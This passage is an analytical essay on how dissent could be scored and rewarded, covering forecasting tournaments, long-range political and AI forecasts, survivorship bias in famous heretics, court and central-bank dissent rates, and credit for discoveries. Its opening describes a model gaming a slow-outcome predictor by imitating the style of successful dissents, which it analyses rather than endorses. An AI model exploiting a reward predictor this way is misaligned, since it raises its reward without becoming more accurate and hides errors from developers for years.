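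Training against the predictor makes its mistakes more common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 dissenting claims are right, and the predictor approves 80% of the right claims and 10% of the wrong ones. It approves 40 right claims and 95 wrong ones, so about 30% of the approved claims are right. If the model learns to imitate the style of successful dissents, and the predictor now approves half of the wrong claims, it approves 40 right claims and 475 wrong ones, and only 8% of the approved claims are right. The average reward has nearly quadrupled, even though the model is right no more often than before.

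Reward models for ordinary tasks have the same weakness, as Shapira and colleagues' study of sycophancy showed. But a developer can find those errors by checking the facts, and then retrain the reward model. If the predictor scores claims that take 30 years to settle, the developer may not learn for decades that the model has been exploiting the predictor's errors.

### Where slow outcomes are still useful

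Some long disputes end soon after a model makes a prediction about them, so a developer can score the prediction after a short wait. In early 2026, a model's training data could have included 80 years of arguments about the unit distance conjecture but not its disproof. A developer could have asked the model how likely Erdős was to be wrong and scored the answer in May.

Such cases may arrive steadily. If 100 correct dissents begin every year and the pattern of delays stays the same, the number vindicated each year will eventually level off at about 100, however long each one takes. A developer can collect the disputes that end after a model's cutoff, including those the dissenters lost, and use them without leakage.

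These cases mostly test judgement near the end of a dispute, when the evidence may be much better than it was for the first dissenters. A model that could recognise in 1965 that geologists were about to accept continental drift might still have dismissed Wegener in 1915. There are also probably too few well-documented cases to train a large model, though a few dozen could be enough to check whether a rubric or a surrogate scores the right side higher.

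Vindication cannot serve as a direct reward when it takes decades, because no model can improve through repeated attempts at that pace. It works when the delay is days or weeks. If the delay is a year or two, a developer could complete a few rounds of training at most, so the outcomes would be more useful for choosing between training methods than for training itself.

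## Whether accuracy on quick questions vouches for dissent on slow ones

If a claim will take 30 years to settle, a scorer can look instead at how its author did on questions that settled within a year or two. Groups make this substitution when they weight people's views on slow questions by track record. It works only if the people who do best on quick questions also do better than others on slow ones, and there is little evidence on whether they do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, suggested checking whether people who are well calibrated over a few years are also well calibrated over longer periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still calls extending track records to long-range questions an open problem.

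Old predictions are of limited help here. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion, so whether the forecast counts as correct depends on how much error the scorer allows. Even a clear success wouldn't show whether the forecaster was also good at quick questions.

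### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 partly to look for a link between accuracy on quick questions and answers to slow ones. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

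Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields did about equally well. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

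Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that kept moving as they had before. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

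The forecasters' largest surprises were about AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
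| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both subjects, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI and more accurate on climate. The two sets of results would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which group to trust on slow questions.

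The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, someone who thinks AI is either much more dangerous or much safer than most people believe can't point to the superior records of those who agree.

### What the missing correlation means

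These correlations compare accuracy on quick questions with opinions on slow ones, because nobody knows yet who is accurate on the slow ones. Skill could carry over completely from quick questions to slow ones without producing a correlation. Suppose the true risk is 4%, and good forecasters put it between 2% and 8% while poor ones put it between 0.5% and 32%. If the people in each group are too high as often as they are too low, both groups have a median of 4%, and knowing that someone is a good forecaster doesn't help to predict whether their estimate is high or low. A correlation appears only if the less accurate people mostly err in one direction.

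The data could also have missed a real correlation. With 169 people, chance alone will often produce correlations as large as 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the accuracy scores then shrinks whatever correlation exists:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. In the Good Judgment Project, rankings in one season correlated at about 0.4 with rankings in the next. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.19. At a reliability of 0.2, it would show up as 0.13, too small to distinguish from chance. The lower reliability may be more realistic for this tournament, because it had only 38 resolved questions and nearly half of the participants were superforecasters, whose skill probably varies less than that of people in general.

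*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) found in simulations that even 100 questions may not be enough to identify the best forecasters. If the true chance is 50% on every question, a perfect forecaster always says 50% and scores exactly 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 0.26, but about one in seven such people will beat 0.25 by luck. In a tournament with one perfect forecaster and 100 people who guess this way, the perfect forecaster would typically finish around 15th.

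The resolved questions also share causes. If the forecasters' errors on different questions have an average pairwise correlation of just 0.1, the formula for correlated judges gives 38/(1 + 37 × 0.1), so the 38 questions provide about as much evidence as eight independent ones.

The strength of the evidence from the AI questions depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the experts' average probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000, so the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But a single wave of progress could have decided all four. In that case, each group's probability for the whole set is the lowest of its four numbers, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the results favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

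The tournament is reasonable evidence that accurate forecasters don't strongly tend toward one particular view of long-run risk, since a true correlation of 0.6 would probably have been visible even with a reliability of 0.2. It is very weak evidence against a modest tendency, and it doesn't show whether good short-run forecasters will be right about 2100. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, when the institute can compare accuracy over two or three years with accuracy over eight.

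### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

Some slow forecasts are now old enough to score. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

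The table gives average Brier scores for specialists and for other well-educated forecasters. The last column shows the score a forecaster would have got by predicting, for every case, the average rate of change that later occurred, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Subject | Horizon | Specialists | Others | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
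| | 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to the rest. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On questions about borders, the specialists had no advantage at any time horizon, and everyone's errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

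The nuclear specialists were ahead at five years and still ahead at 25, which is the best available evidence that an early advantage can last. The border specialists were never ahead. But the horizons overlap. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so anyone who had predicted this in 1997 got credit at 5, 10 and 25 years for the same event. All the nuclear successes came from only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also identified specialists by their professional work, not their past accuracy, so the results are better evidence for listening to people who know the subject than for listening to people with good scores on other subjects.

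Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They also note that almost two-thirds of all the probabilities were zero, partly because the scale had nothing between 0 and 10%. They chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they don't claim that people can predict 25 years ahead on most questions.

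In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups' averages were nearly the same over longer periods, at 29% and 30% for 50 years and 40% and 42% for 100, so the specialists' better record doesn't help anyone decide what to believe about 2097. The same could be true of the 2022 tournament.

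The specialists' good scores on nuclear war also depended on there being no war. If one had broken out before 2007, their average Brier score on those questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others. This is a problem for anyone who dissents by warning of a rare catastrophe. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, which adds up to 22% over 25 years. In the 78% of possible histories without a war, a forecaster who says 22% will get a worse score than one who says zero. Tetlock and colleagues suggest scoring such questions by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. This severely penalises people who gave almost no chance to a disaster that occurs, but until one does, the forecaster who said zero still has the better record.

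### Forecasts of AI progress

AI offers a faster test because many people made predictions about it and some have already been settled. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who assumed that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

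The size of the errors varied greatly:

- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July.
- Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% in September.
- In late 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

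However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic growth or employment. Todd himself appears to have erred in the other direction when he expected leading AI companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

Superforecasters had excellent records on politics and economics, but they did worse on AI than people with weaker records who knew more about it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by Scott Alexander, gives two possible explanations. The first is that the superforecasters may have been unlucky just once, because different AI abilities tend to improve together, and their methods may work again in future. The second is that those methods may fail on AI. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, but in AI, reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from using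 more computing power, may have worked better.

The second explanation has become more plausible because the error has recurred. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Participants in the 2022 tournament did the same, and so did the forecasters Todd examined in 2025. Forecasters had time to learn from the earlier errors, so the later ones are partly new evidence against their methods.

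The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several AI systems that match the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander notes that these systems have also underestimated AI progress. Their ForecastBench scores can't establish that they would be reliable on questions that take decades to resolve.

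Someone who forecasts AI accurately in the short run isn't necessarily right about the long run. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They did much worse on the combined revenue of three AI companies, predicting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. People who expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate overall as people who expected this later.

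Epoch AI's example of two forecasters suggests why. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expects human-level AI far sooner than Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take decades. One of their main disagreements is whether high benchmark scores mean that AI is close to doing people's jobs. If both predicted next year's scores perfectly, their accuracy would not be evidence for either side of that disagreement.

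### How much one correct story should count

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a year-by-year story about the development of AI called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table lists some of what they found.

| The 2021 story | What happened |
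|---|---|
| AI revenue covers training costs of over $100 million in 2023 | Roughly correct |
| The US and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | Correct, but it began in 2022 |
| By 2025, developers care less about size and more about letting models work for longer in organised groups | Largely correct |
| Developers train such agents on games like Diplomacy | They mostly used coding, mathematics and web research |
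| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse |
| AI assistants become practical in 2026 | Correct |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate political camps by 2026 | Mostly wrong |

Kokotajlo said he had worked out the obvious next step at each stage of the technology and "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". He also admitted that some of his predictions were too imprecise to judge how wrong they were. Nobody had set rules in 2021 for scoring the story, so he and Collier had to decide what counted as a hit.

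Collier asked how much this record should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, which ends with superhuman AI systems escaping human control. Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The later scenario looks fewer years ahead, which makes it easier to get right, but it also requires more changes in the technology, including very large teams of agents, models that keep learning while in use, entirely new designs, and an explosive acceleration in AI research.

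The case for trusting the forecasters much more is that few people saw any of this coming. Collier, who calls herself a moderate by instinct, concedes that bold forecasters have so far had the better record on AI. Matthews reached a similar conclusion about the people whose worries he had dismissed in 2015. *AI 2027* has held up fairly well, since Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it predicted, and it even underestimated revenue.

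The case for caution is that the scenario's most important claims are of a different kind. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but denies that this makes them right about AI transforming the world. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, foresaw what software would be able to do but misjudged its effect on hospitals. In 2016 he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. In a 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said that regulators have now approved around a hundred AI systems for reading scans. But cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and radiologists do much more than he had realised. He had based his idea of the job on one former student who didn't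 like talking to people.

A rough calculation can include both arguments. Suppose that 10% of people who write bold stories about AI understand how it develops. They produce a story as accurate as Kokotajlo's 30% of the time, and everyone else does so 3% of the time. One such story raises the chance that its author is in the first group from 10% to 53%. Suppose also that the author's next scenario needs four further developments, and that people in the first group are right about each one 80% of the time, while the others are right 50% of the time. The earlier story then raises the chance that all four are right from about 10% to about 25%.

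That is a large increase, but the scenario still probably won't happen as written. If the new developments depend on things the author has never had to predict, such as how governments react, the 80% is too high and the increase is smaller. If they follow from the same reasoning that worked before, the 80% may be about right. Most of the disagreement about *AI 2027* is about which of these is true, and the 2021 story doesn't show which.

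### Quick questions that bear on the slow claim

A scorer can learn more by choosing quick questions that the two sides of a slow dispute answer differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. Suppose that people who expect human-level AI by 2030 give a milestone an 80% chance, and people who don't expect it give 30%. If the milestone arrives on time, the odds in favour of the first view should rise by a factor of 2.7. If it doesn't, they should fall by a factor of 3.5. If both sides give a milestone 60%, the result may help show who forecasts carefully, but it isn't evidence for either view. Lifland and Erdil disagree about what benchmark scores mean for jobs, so a useful question for them might be how much paid work AI systems will do without supervision next year.

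This approach tests the claim more than the person, so it works even if skill doesn't carry over from one subject to another. But the answer to the quick question has to follow from the slow claim. Wegener would have failed a quick test of his estimate of Greenland's speed, but the theory of continental drift didn't depend on that speed. A scorer in the 1920s should have tested something that every version of the theory had to predict, such as that geologists would keep finding matching rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic.

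## What remembered heretics leave out

People still read Kokotajlo's 2021 story about AI because so much of it came true, while few reread the forecasts from that year that failed. People remember dissenters in a similar way. When asked for someone experts wrongly dismissed, they tend to name Galileo, who argued that the Earth goes round the Sun. Others name Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors in Vienna disinfect their hands before examining women in labour, or Marshall and Warren, who linked ulcers to bacteria. All of them were right about the main point, which is largely why anyone remembers them. Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that got through a filter.

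### How memory turns 2% into 67%

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 dissents are right, and that people remember half of the right ones and 0.5% of the wrong ones. They then remember ten right dissents and about five wrong ones. Anyone who reasons from the remembered cases will think that dissenters are right 67% of the time, when the true rate is 2%.

The general rule is:

odds among remembered cases = true odds × (share of right cases remembered / share of wrong cases remembered)

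In the example, the true odds are 20 to 980 and the ratio is 100, so the odds among remembered cases are about 2 to 1. The success rate among remembered cases would be 17% with a ratio of 10 and 95% with a ratio of 1,000. Reading about more famous cases doesn't help, because they were all selected in the same way. Someone who knew the ratio could correct for it, but working it out requires a count of the forgotten cases.

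Whether a dissent is remembered can depend heavily on whether it is later vindicated. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, and Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only dissenter. In 1905 a legal writer cited his opinion as an example of the most harmful kind of dissent. A long 1917 article about Harlan's dissents gave the opinion one sentence, and in 1949 none of his important civil rights dissents appeared in the three most popular casebooks on constitutional law. Harlan became a folk hero after the Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954.

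Justices Benjamin Curtis and Peter Daniel served together in the 1850s. Curtis cast only 12 dissenting votes, but he is famous for one of them, against the *Dred Scott* ruling that black Americans couldn't be citizens. Daniel dissented far more often, mostly in defense of slavery and the rights of states, and hardly anyone remembers his dissents.

### The Galileo gambit

Some people take experts' rejection of their ideas as a sign that they are right, because experts also rejected Galileo, and he was right. In *The Galileo Gambit*, the surgeon David Gorski, who blogs as Orac (2017), criticises promoters of dubious medical treatments for arguing this way, and quotes the writer Michael Shermer's reply that "heresy does not equal correctness". The astronomer Carl Sagan made the same point by noting that people laughed at the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

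Expert rejection would be evidence for a claim only if experts rejected right claims more often than wrong ones. Suppose they reject 90% of right dissents and 99% of wrong ones. Of the 1,000 dissents in the example, they reject 18 of the 20 right ones and about 970 of the 980 wrong ones. About 1.8% of the rejected dissents are then right, compared with 2% of all dissents and about 17% of the dozen or so that the experts accept.

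Rejection in this example is therefore evidence against a claim, but only slight evidence, because these experts reject nearly everything. A dissenter can fairly say that rejection doesn't prove them wrong, as long as they offer some other reason to think they are right.

### The ulcer legend

Marshall and Warren, who linked bacteria to ulcers, did face opposition. Many doctors thought that bacteria couldn't live in stomach acid, and in 1983 an Australian society of gastroenterologists rejected Marshall's paper for its annual meeting, although it accepted 56 of 67 submissions. But *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published letters from both men that same year. In the popular version of the story, which omits the letters, the medical profession ridiculed the two men until Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and proved everyone wrong.

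Their evidence was much weaker at first than it later became:

| Year | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | In a study of 100 patients, all 13 with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria. | Many people without ulcers had them too. |
| 1984 | Marshall drank the bacteria and his stomach became inflamed. | He was one person, and he didn't get an ulcer. |
| 1988 | In a trial of 100 ulcer patients, healed ulcers returned within a year in 21% of those whose bacteria had cleared, and in 84% of those who still had them. | The trial was fairly small. |

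In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection. That was 11 years after the first letters and six years after the trial, whereas Wegener's theory took half a century to be accepted. The physician Kimball Atwood, who compared the legend with the medical literature of the time, argued that the early scepticism was reasonable and faded as the evidence improved. For most of the 1980s, experts didn't have the proof that they ignore in the legend. The six years between the trial and the recommendation were still a long time for patients whose ulcers kept coming back.

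Galileo's story is also less simple than its legend. The Church did ban his book and confine him to his house, though he probably never muttered "And yet it moves". His favourite argument for the Earth's motion, based on the tides, was wrong. Astronomers also had a good objection, since the Earth's motion should make nearby stars appear to shift, and nobody measured such a shift until 1838.

Semmelweis had much better evidence. He introduced handwashing with a chlorine solution in 1847, and the death rate among mothers in his clinic fell from 11.4% in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848. Several of Vienna's leading physicians supported him, but he didn't publish a full account until 1861, which made it harder for others to judge his case.

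### Counting the failures too

Estimating how often dissenters are right requires a list of dissents compiled without regard to how they turned out. Courts keep such lists because they publish dissents whether or not anyone later agrees with them.

According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight*, the political scientists Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson collected 5,795 Supreme Court dissents from 1937 to 2014. Later majority opinions cited 923 of them (16%) at least once without criticism. Counting such a citation as vindication is generous, since a judge can cite a dissent on a minor point without accepting its conclusion.

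Under a stricter definition, in which a dissent succeeds only if it becomes law, even the most admired dissenters have low success rates. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented 173 times in 30 years. By a 1948 count, nine of those, or 5%, had become law. For at least two of the nine, the later Court cited neither Holmes's opinion nor the case in which he wrote it, so he may have predicted the change without influencing it. More of his dissents could have become law since then. But Holmes is famous partly because his dissents did unusually well, so the rate for a typical justice is probably lower.

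Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* measures how often the majority's view was later overruled. The Court has issued 29,202 rulings since its founding and has overturned 292 of its own decisions, or 1%. The overturned decisions had stood for an average of 29 years, and ten had lasted at least a century. The rate for rulings with a dissent is probably higher, because the total includes unanimous rulings. A dissenter can also win without the Court overturning anything, as when Congress changes the law.

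Dissenters on central bank committees do much better. These committees vote on interest rates, and a dissenter usually wants a higher or lower rate than the majority. VoxEU's *Central banks voting records and future policy* compared minority votes with what each committee did next. The last column gives the share of minority votes that correctly signalled the direction of policy.

| Country | Votes that weren't unanimous | Correct signals |
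|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 19% | 80% |
| Czech Republic | 46% | 71% |
| Hungary | 70% | 67% |
| Poland | 46% | 64% |
| United Kingdom | 59% | 54% |
| United States | – | 54% |

Guessing between "higher" and "lower" would be right about half the time, so the British and American figures are unimpressive. Rates also tend to move in the same direction for months, so a member who wants a rise slightly sooner than everyone else will often look prescient. A better test is whether the votes contain information that other people don't already have. In the five European countries, Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal found that voting records helped predict future policy even after accounting for what financial markets expected.

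Vindication here means only that the committee later moved in the direction the dissenter had wanted. If it raised rates and caused an unnecessary recession, the member who had wanted to raise them earlier would still count as right. To find out whether the dissenters understood the economy better, a scorer would have to compare their votes with later inflation and unemployment.

Medical journals provide a third list. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading journals. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 eventually appeared elsewhere. Vindication here means citations. The journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

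The journals rejected 92% of the papers that were eventually published, so even if they had chosen by lottery, they would have had about a one in three chance of rejecting all 14. The result suggests that editors are poor at spotting the very best papers, not that they are biased against them. The 14 were also only 1.5% of the rejected manuscripts, so a rejected paper was unlikely to be one of the best.

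Siler and colleagues found that the journals' decisions were generally good, and papers with better reviews tended to get more citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* similarly reports that rejected papers went on to receive only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journals that eventually published them. Neither study is specifically about dissent. Editors reject papers for being dull, flawed or unsuitable for their readers, as well as for challenging accepted views.

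These rates range from 1% to 80%, so dissent has no single base rate. A committee member who disagrees about the direction of interest rates has expert knowledge and is answering a question with few possible answers, while a justice who dissents on a constitutional principle may be asking a future Court to abandon decades of law.

### What famous cases would teach a model

A developer who wants examples of valuable dissent could easily end up with a collection of famous heretics. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 dissents are right, and that half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones are angry, so tone doesn't predict accuracy. But people remember angry writing better, so of the dissents that were right, they remember eight of the ten angry ones and only two of the ten calm ones.

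Eight of the developer's ten successes are now angry. A model that learns to imitate them, or to distinguish them from ordinary agreement, will probably learn that anger is a mark of valuable dissent. If it then selected the angry dissents from all 1,000, it would pick 500, of which ten are right, and that 2% is no better than choosing at random. The training set leaves out the 490 angry dissents that were wrong because almost nobody remembers them. If it had included them, the developer would have noticed the problem.

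Supreme Court dissents provide some evidence that style matters in this way. Hinkle and Nelson's *How to Lose Cases and Influence People* (2017) found that later majority opinions cite a dissent more often if it contains more negative emotion and more distinctive words. In 1983, for example, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor proposed a new test for restrictions on abortion in a dissent with 55 negative emotional words and 126 distinctive ones, compared with averages of 27 and 31 for all dissents. The Court adopted a version of her test in 1992 and abandoned it in 2022, so a scorer's verdict on her dissent would depend on the year it was made.

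A better training set would start from a complete list of dissents. A random sample of 1,000 of the dissents Hinkle and Nelson studied would contain about 160 that a later majority cited favourably or neutrally and about 840 that no later majority cited that way, so it would include plenty of angry failures alongside angry successes. This wouldn't entirely remove the problem, because citations depend partly on style. The developer could also have someone restate every dissent in plain language before training, so that the model has to learn from the arguments.

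### Right and unrecorded

People forget dissenters who were right as well as those who were wrong. In 1958, more than 20 years before Warren noticed bacteria in stomach samples, a Greek doctor named John Lykoudis began treating ulcers with antibiotics. A leading American medical journal rejected his paper, a disciplinary committee in Greece fined him, and he died in 1980. He never ran a controlled trial, so his colleagues had some reason to doubt him. Few people would know his name today if Marshall and Warren's success hadn't led others to look for predecessors.

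A scorer who relied on citations would miss some vindicated dissents, even in an official record. Krishnakumar (2000), in *On the Evolution of the Canonical Dissent*, counted a Supreme Court dissent as canonical if later opinions of the Court had cited it favourably at least ten times. Several vindicated dissents fall well short of that number. In 1870 Justice Samuel Miller argued in dissent that Congress could make paper money legal tender. The Court adopted his view about a year later but, embarrassed by the quick reversal, didn't mention his dissent. Harlan's 1895 dissent in favour of a federal income tax was vindicated by a constitutional amendment, so the Court never had to cite it to explain a change of mind.

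The dissenters who become famous may not have been the most isolated. Hanson argues in *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose* that celebrated contrarians usually had powerful allies and later exaggerated how weak they had been. Isolated dissenters can easily lose credit to people who copy them. One of Hanson's readers cites the investor Michael Burry, who worked alone and was a poor speaker. Many of the investors who profited from the American housing crash had copied his ideas, and the reader thinks people know Burry was first only because his bets left a record.

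Other dissenters never go on the record. The political scientists Lee Epstein, Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth compared the Supreme Court's private votes from the late 1800s with its published decisions. The justices disagreed privately in 40% of cases, but only 9% of the published decisions had a dissent. Some justices may have changed their minds after more discussion, but others probably kept quiet to present a united front.

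Members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee have a practical reason to avoid casting dissenting votes. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, found that members who dissent have much less influence at later meetings. At one meeting, a member voted with the majority to leave policy alone while warning that markets might treat inaction as tightening. Anyone who counted only votes would record that member as agreeing. In medicine, 189 of the manuscripts that Siler and colleagues followed disappeared or changed so much that nobody could trace them, and any that were never published couldn't collect citations.

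Silence can bias the base rate in either direction. Suppose 1,000 people dissent openly and 20 are right, while another 3,000 keep their objections to themselves and 150 are right. The true success rate is then 170 out of 4,000, or about 4%, which is about twice the 2% rate among those who spoke. This could happen if careful people with good reputations have the most to lose by speaking up. If people mostly stay quiet because they doubt their own arguments, the true rate could be lower than 2%. A committee could find out which is the case by collecting written opinions before each discussion, much as Mansuri and colleagues asked their AI agents for private answers.

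## How to divide credit among many dissenters

Even with a complete record of who dissented and when, a scorer must decide how much credit each dissenter deserves. When a minority view wins, the people who can claim credit include those who proposed it first, those who found the evidence, those who persuaded everyone else, and those who joined once it looked likely to win.

Suppose the consensus among doctors is that a common drug has a 5% chance of damaging the heart. Ruth notices several odd deaths among her patients and blames the drug, which raises the consensus estimate to 20%. Sam searches hospital records, finds more heart failure among people taking the drug, and raises the estimate to 60%. Tara writes a review that answers the main objections and raises it to 90%. Another 97 doctors then announce that they agree. A large trial later proves all 100 right.

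### Why a flat reward pays for copying

If everyone on the winning side gets $1,000, a doctor who dissents when the consensus gives that view a 5% chance of being right can expect about $50 by that estimate. Waiting until the estimate reaches 90% raises the expected payment to $900 and requires no research. Splitting a fixed prize of $100,000 limits the total cost but still rewards people for copying earlier dissenters. Ruth, Sam and Tara would have received $33,333 each if only they had shared the prize, but the 97 latecomers reduce each share to $1,000.

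The relative score solves part of the problem, since a doctor who says 90% when the consensus is already 90% scores zero. But a friend who repeats Ruth's 20% before the consensus moves gets the same score as Ruth. That may not matter to someone looking for people with good judgement, since one person's score doesn't reduce another's, but it matters for a prize or a promotion.

### Priority

The sociologist Robert Merton described scientists' rule that credit belongs to whoever made the discovery first. Under a strict version of this rule, Ruth gets all the credit.

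In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens defends giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, though this seems harsh on whoever comes second. A second success usually adds little, so society benefits when researchers spread out over several approaches. Strevens argues that the priority rule encourages them to do this.

*Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) gives an example with 100 scientists and two approaches. If n people work on the more promising approach, it succeeds with probability n/(n + 10), while the other succeeds with probability n/(n + 50) if n people work on it. The best split is 70 scientists on the first approach and 30 on the second, which gives a 92.2% chance of at least one success, compared with 90.9% if everyone chooses the first.

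Priority can reward an unpopular choice. Suppose the first team to succeed splits the credit equally among its members, and each team is equally likely to be first if both succeed. When all 100 scientists work on the promising approach, each can expect 0.91% of the credit. A scientist who switches to the other approach can expect 1.07%, even though one person working on it has only a 2% chance of success, because that scientist wouldn't have to share the credit.

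Crediting whoever was first works less well when several people make the same discovery independently. Merton thought this was normal. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have a single discoverer.

Rubin and Schneider argue that when two people make the same discovery, credit often goes to the better-connected one, because scientists credit whoever they hear about first. In their model, news of the discovery spreads through a network of 100 scientists, and a discoverer wins if at least two thirds of the community credit them. When one discoverer came from a long-established group and the other from a group that had entered the field later, the established scientist won 42.3% of the time and lost 16.7%; the rest were ties. The two groups were equally able, and nobody in the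 model was prejudiced.

In 1932 John von Neumann published a supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann dissented in 1935, pointing out a flaw in the proof, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964 and got the credit. By then, physicists had a working example of the kind of theory that von Neumann had apparently ruled out, so they were more willing to listen.

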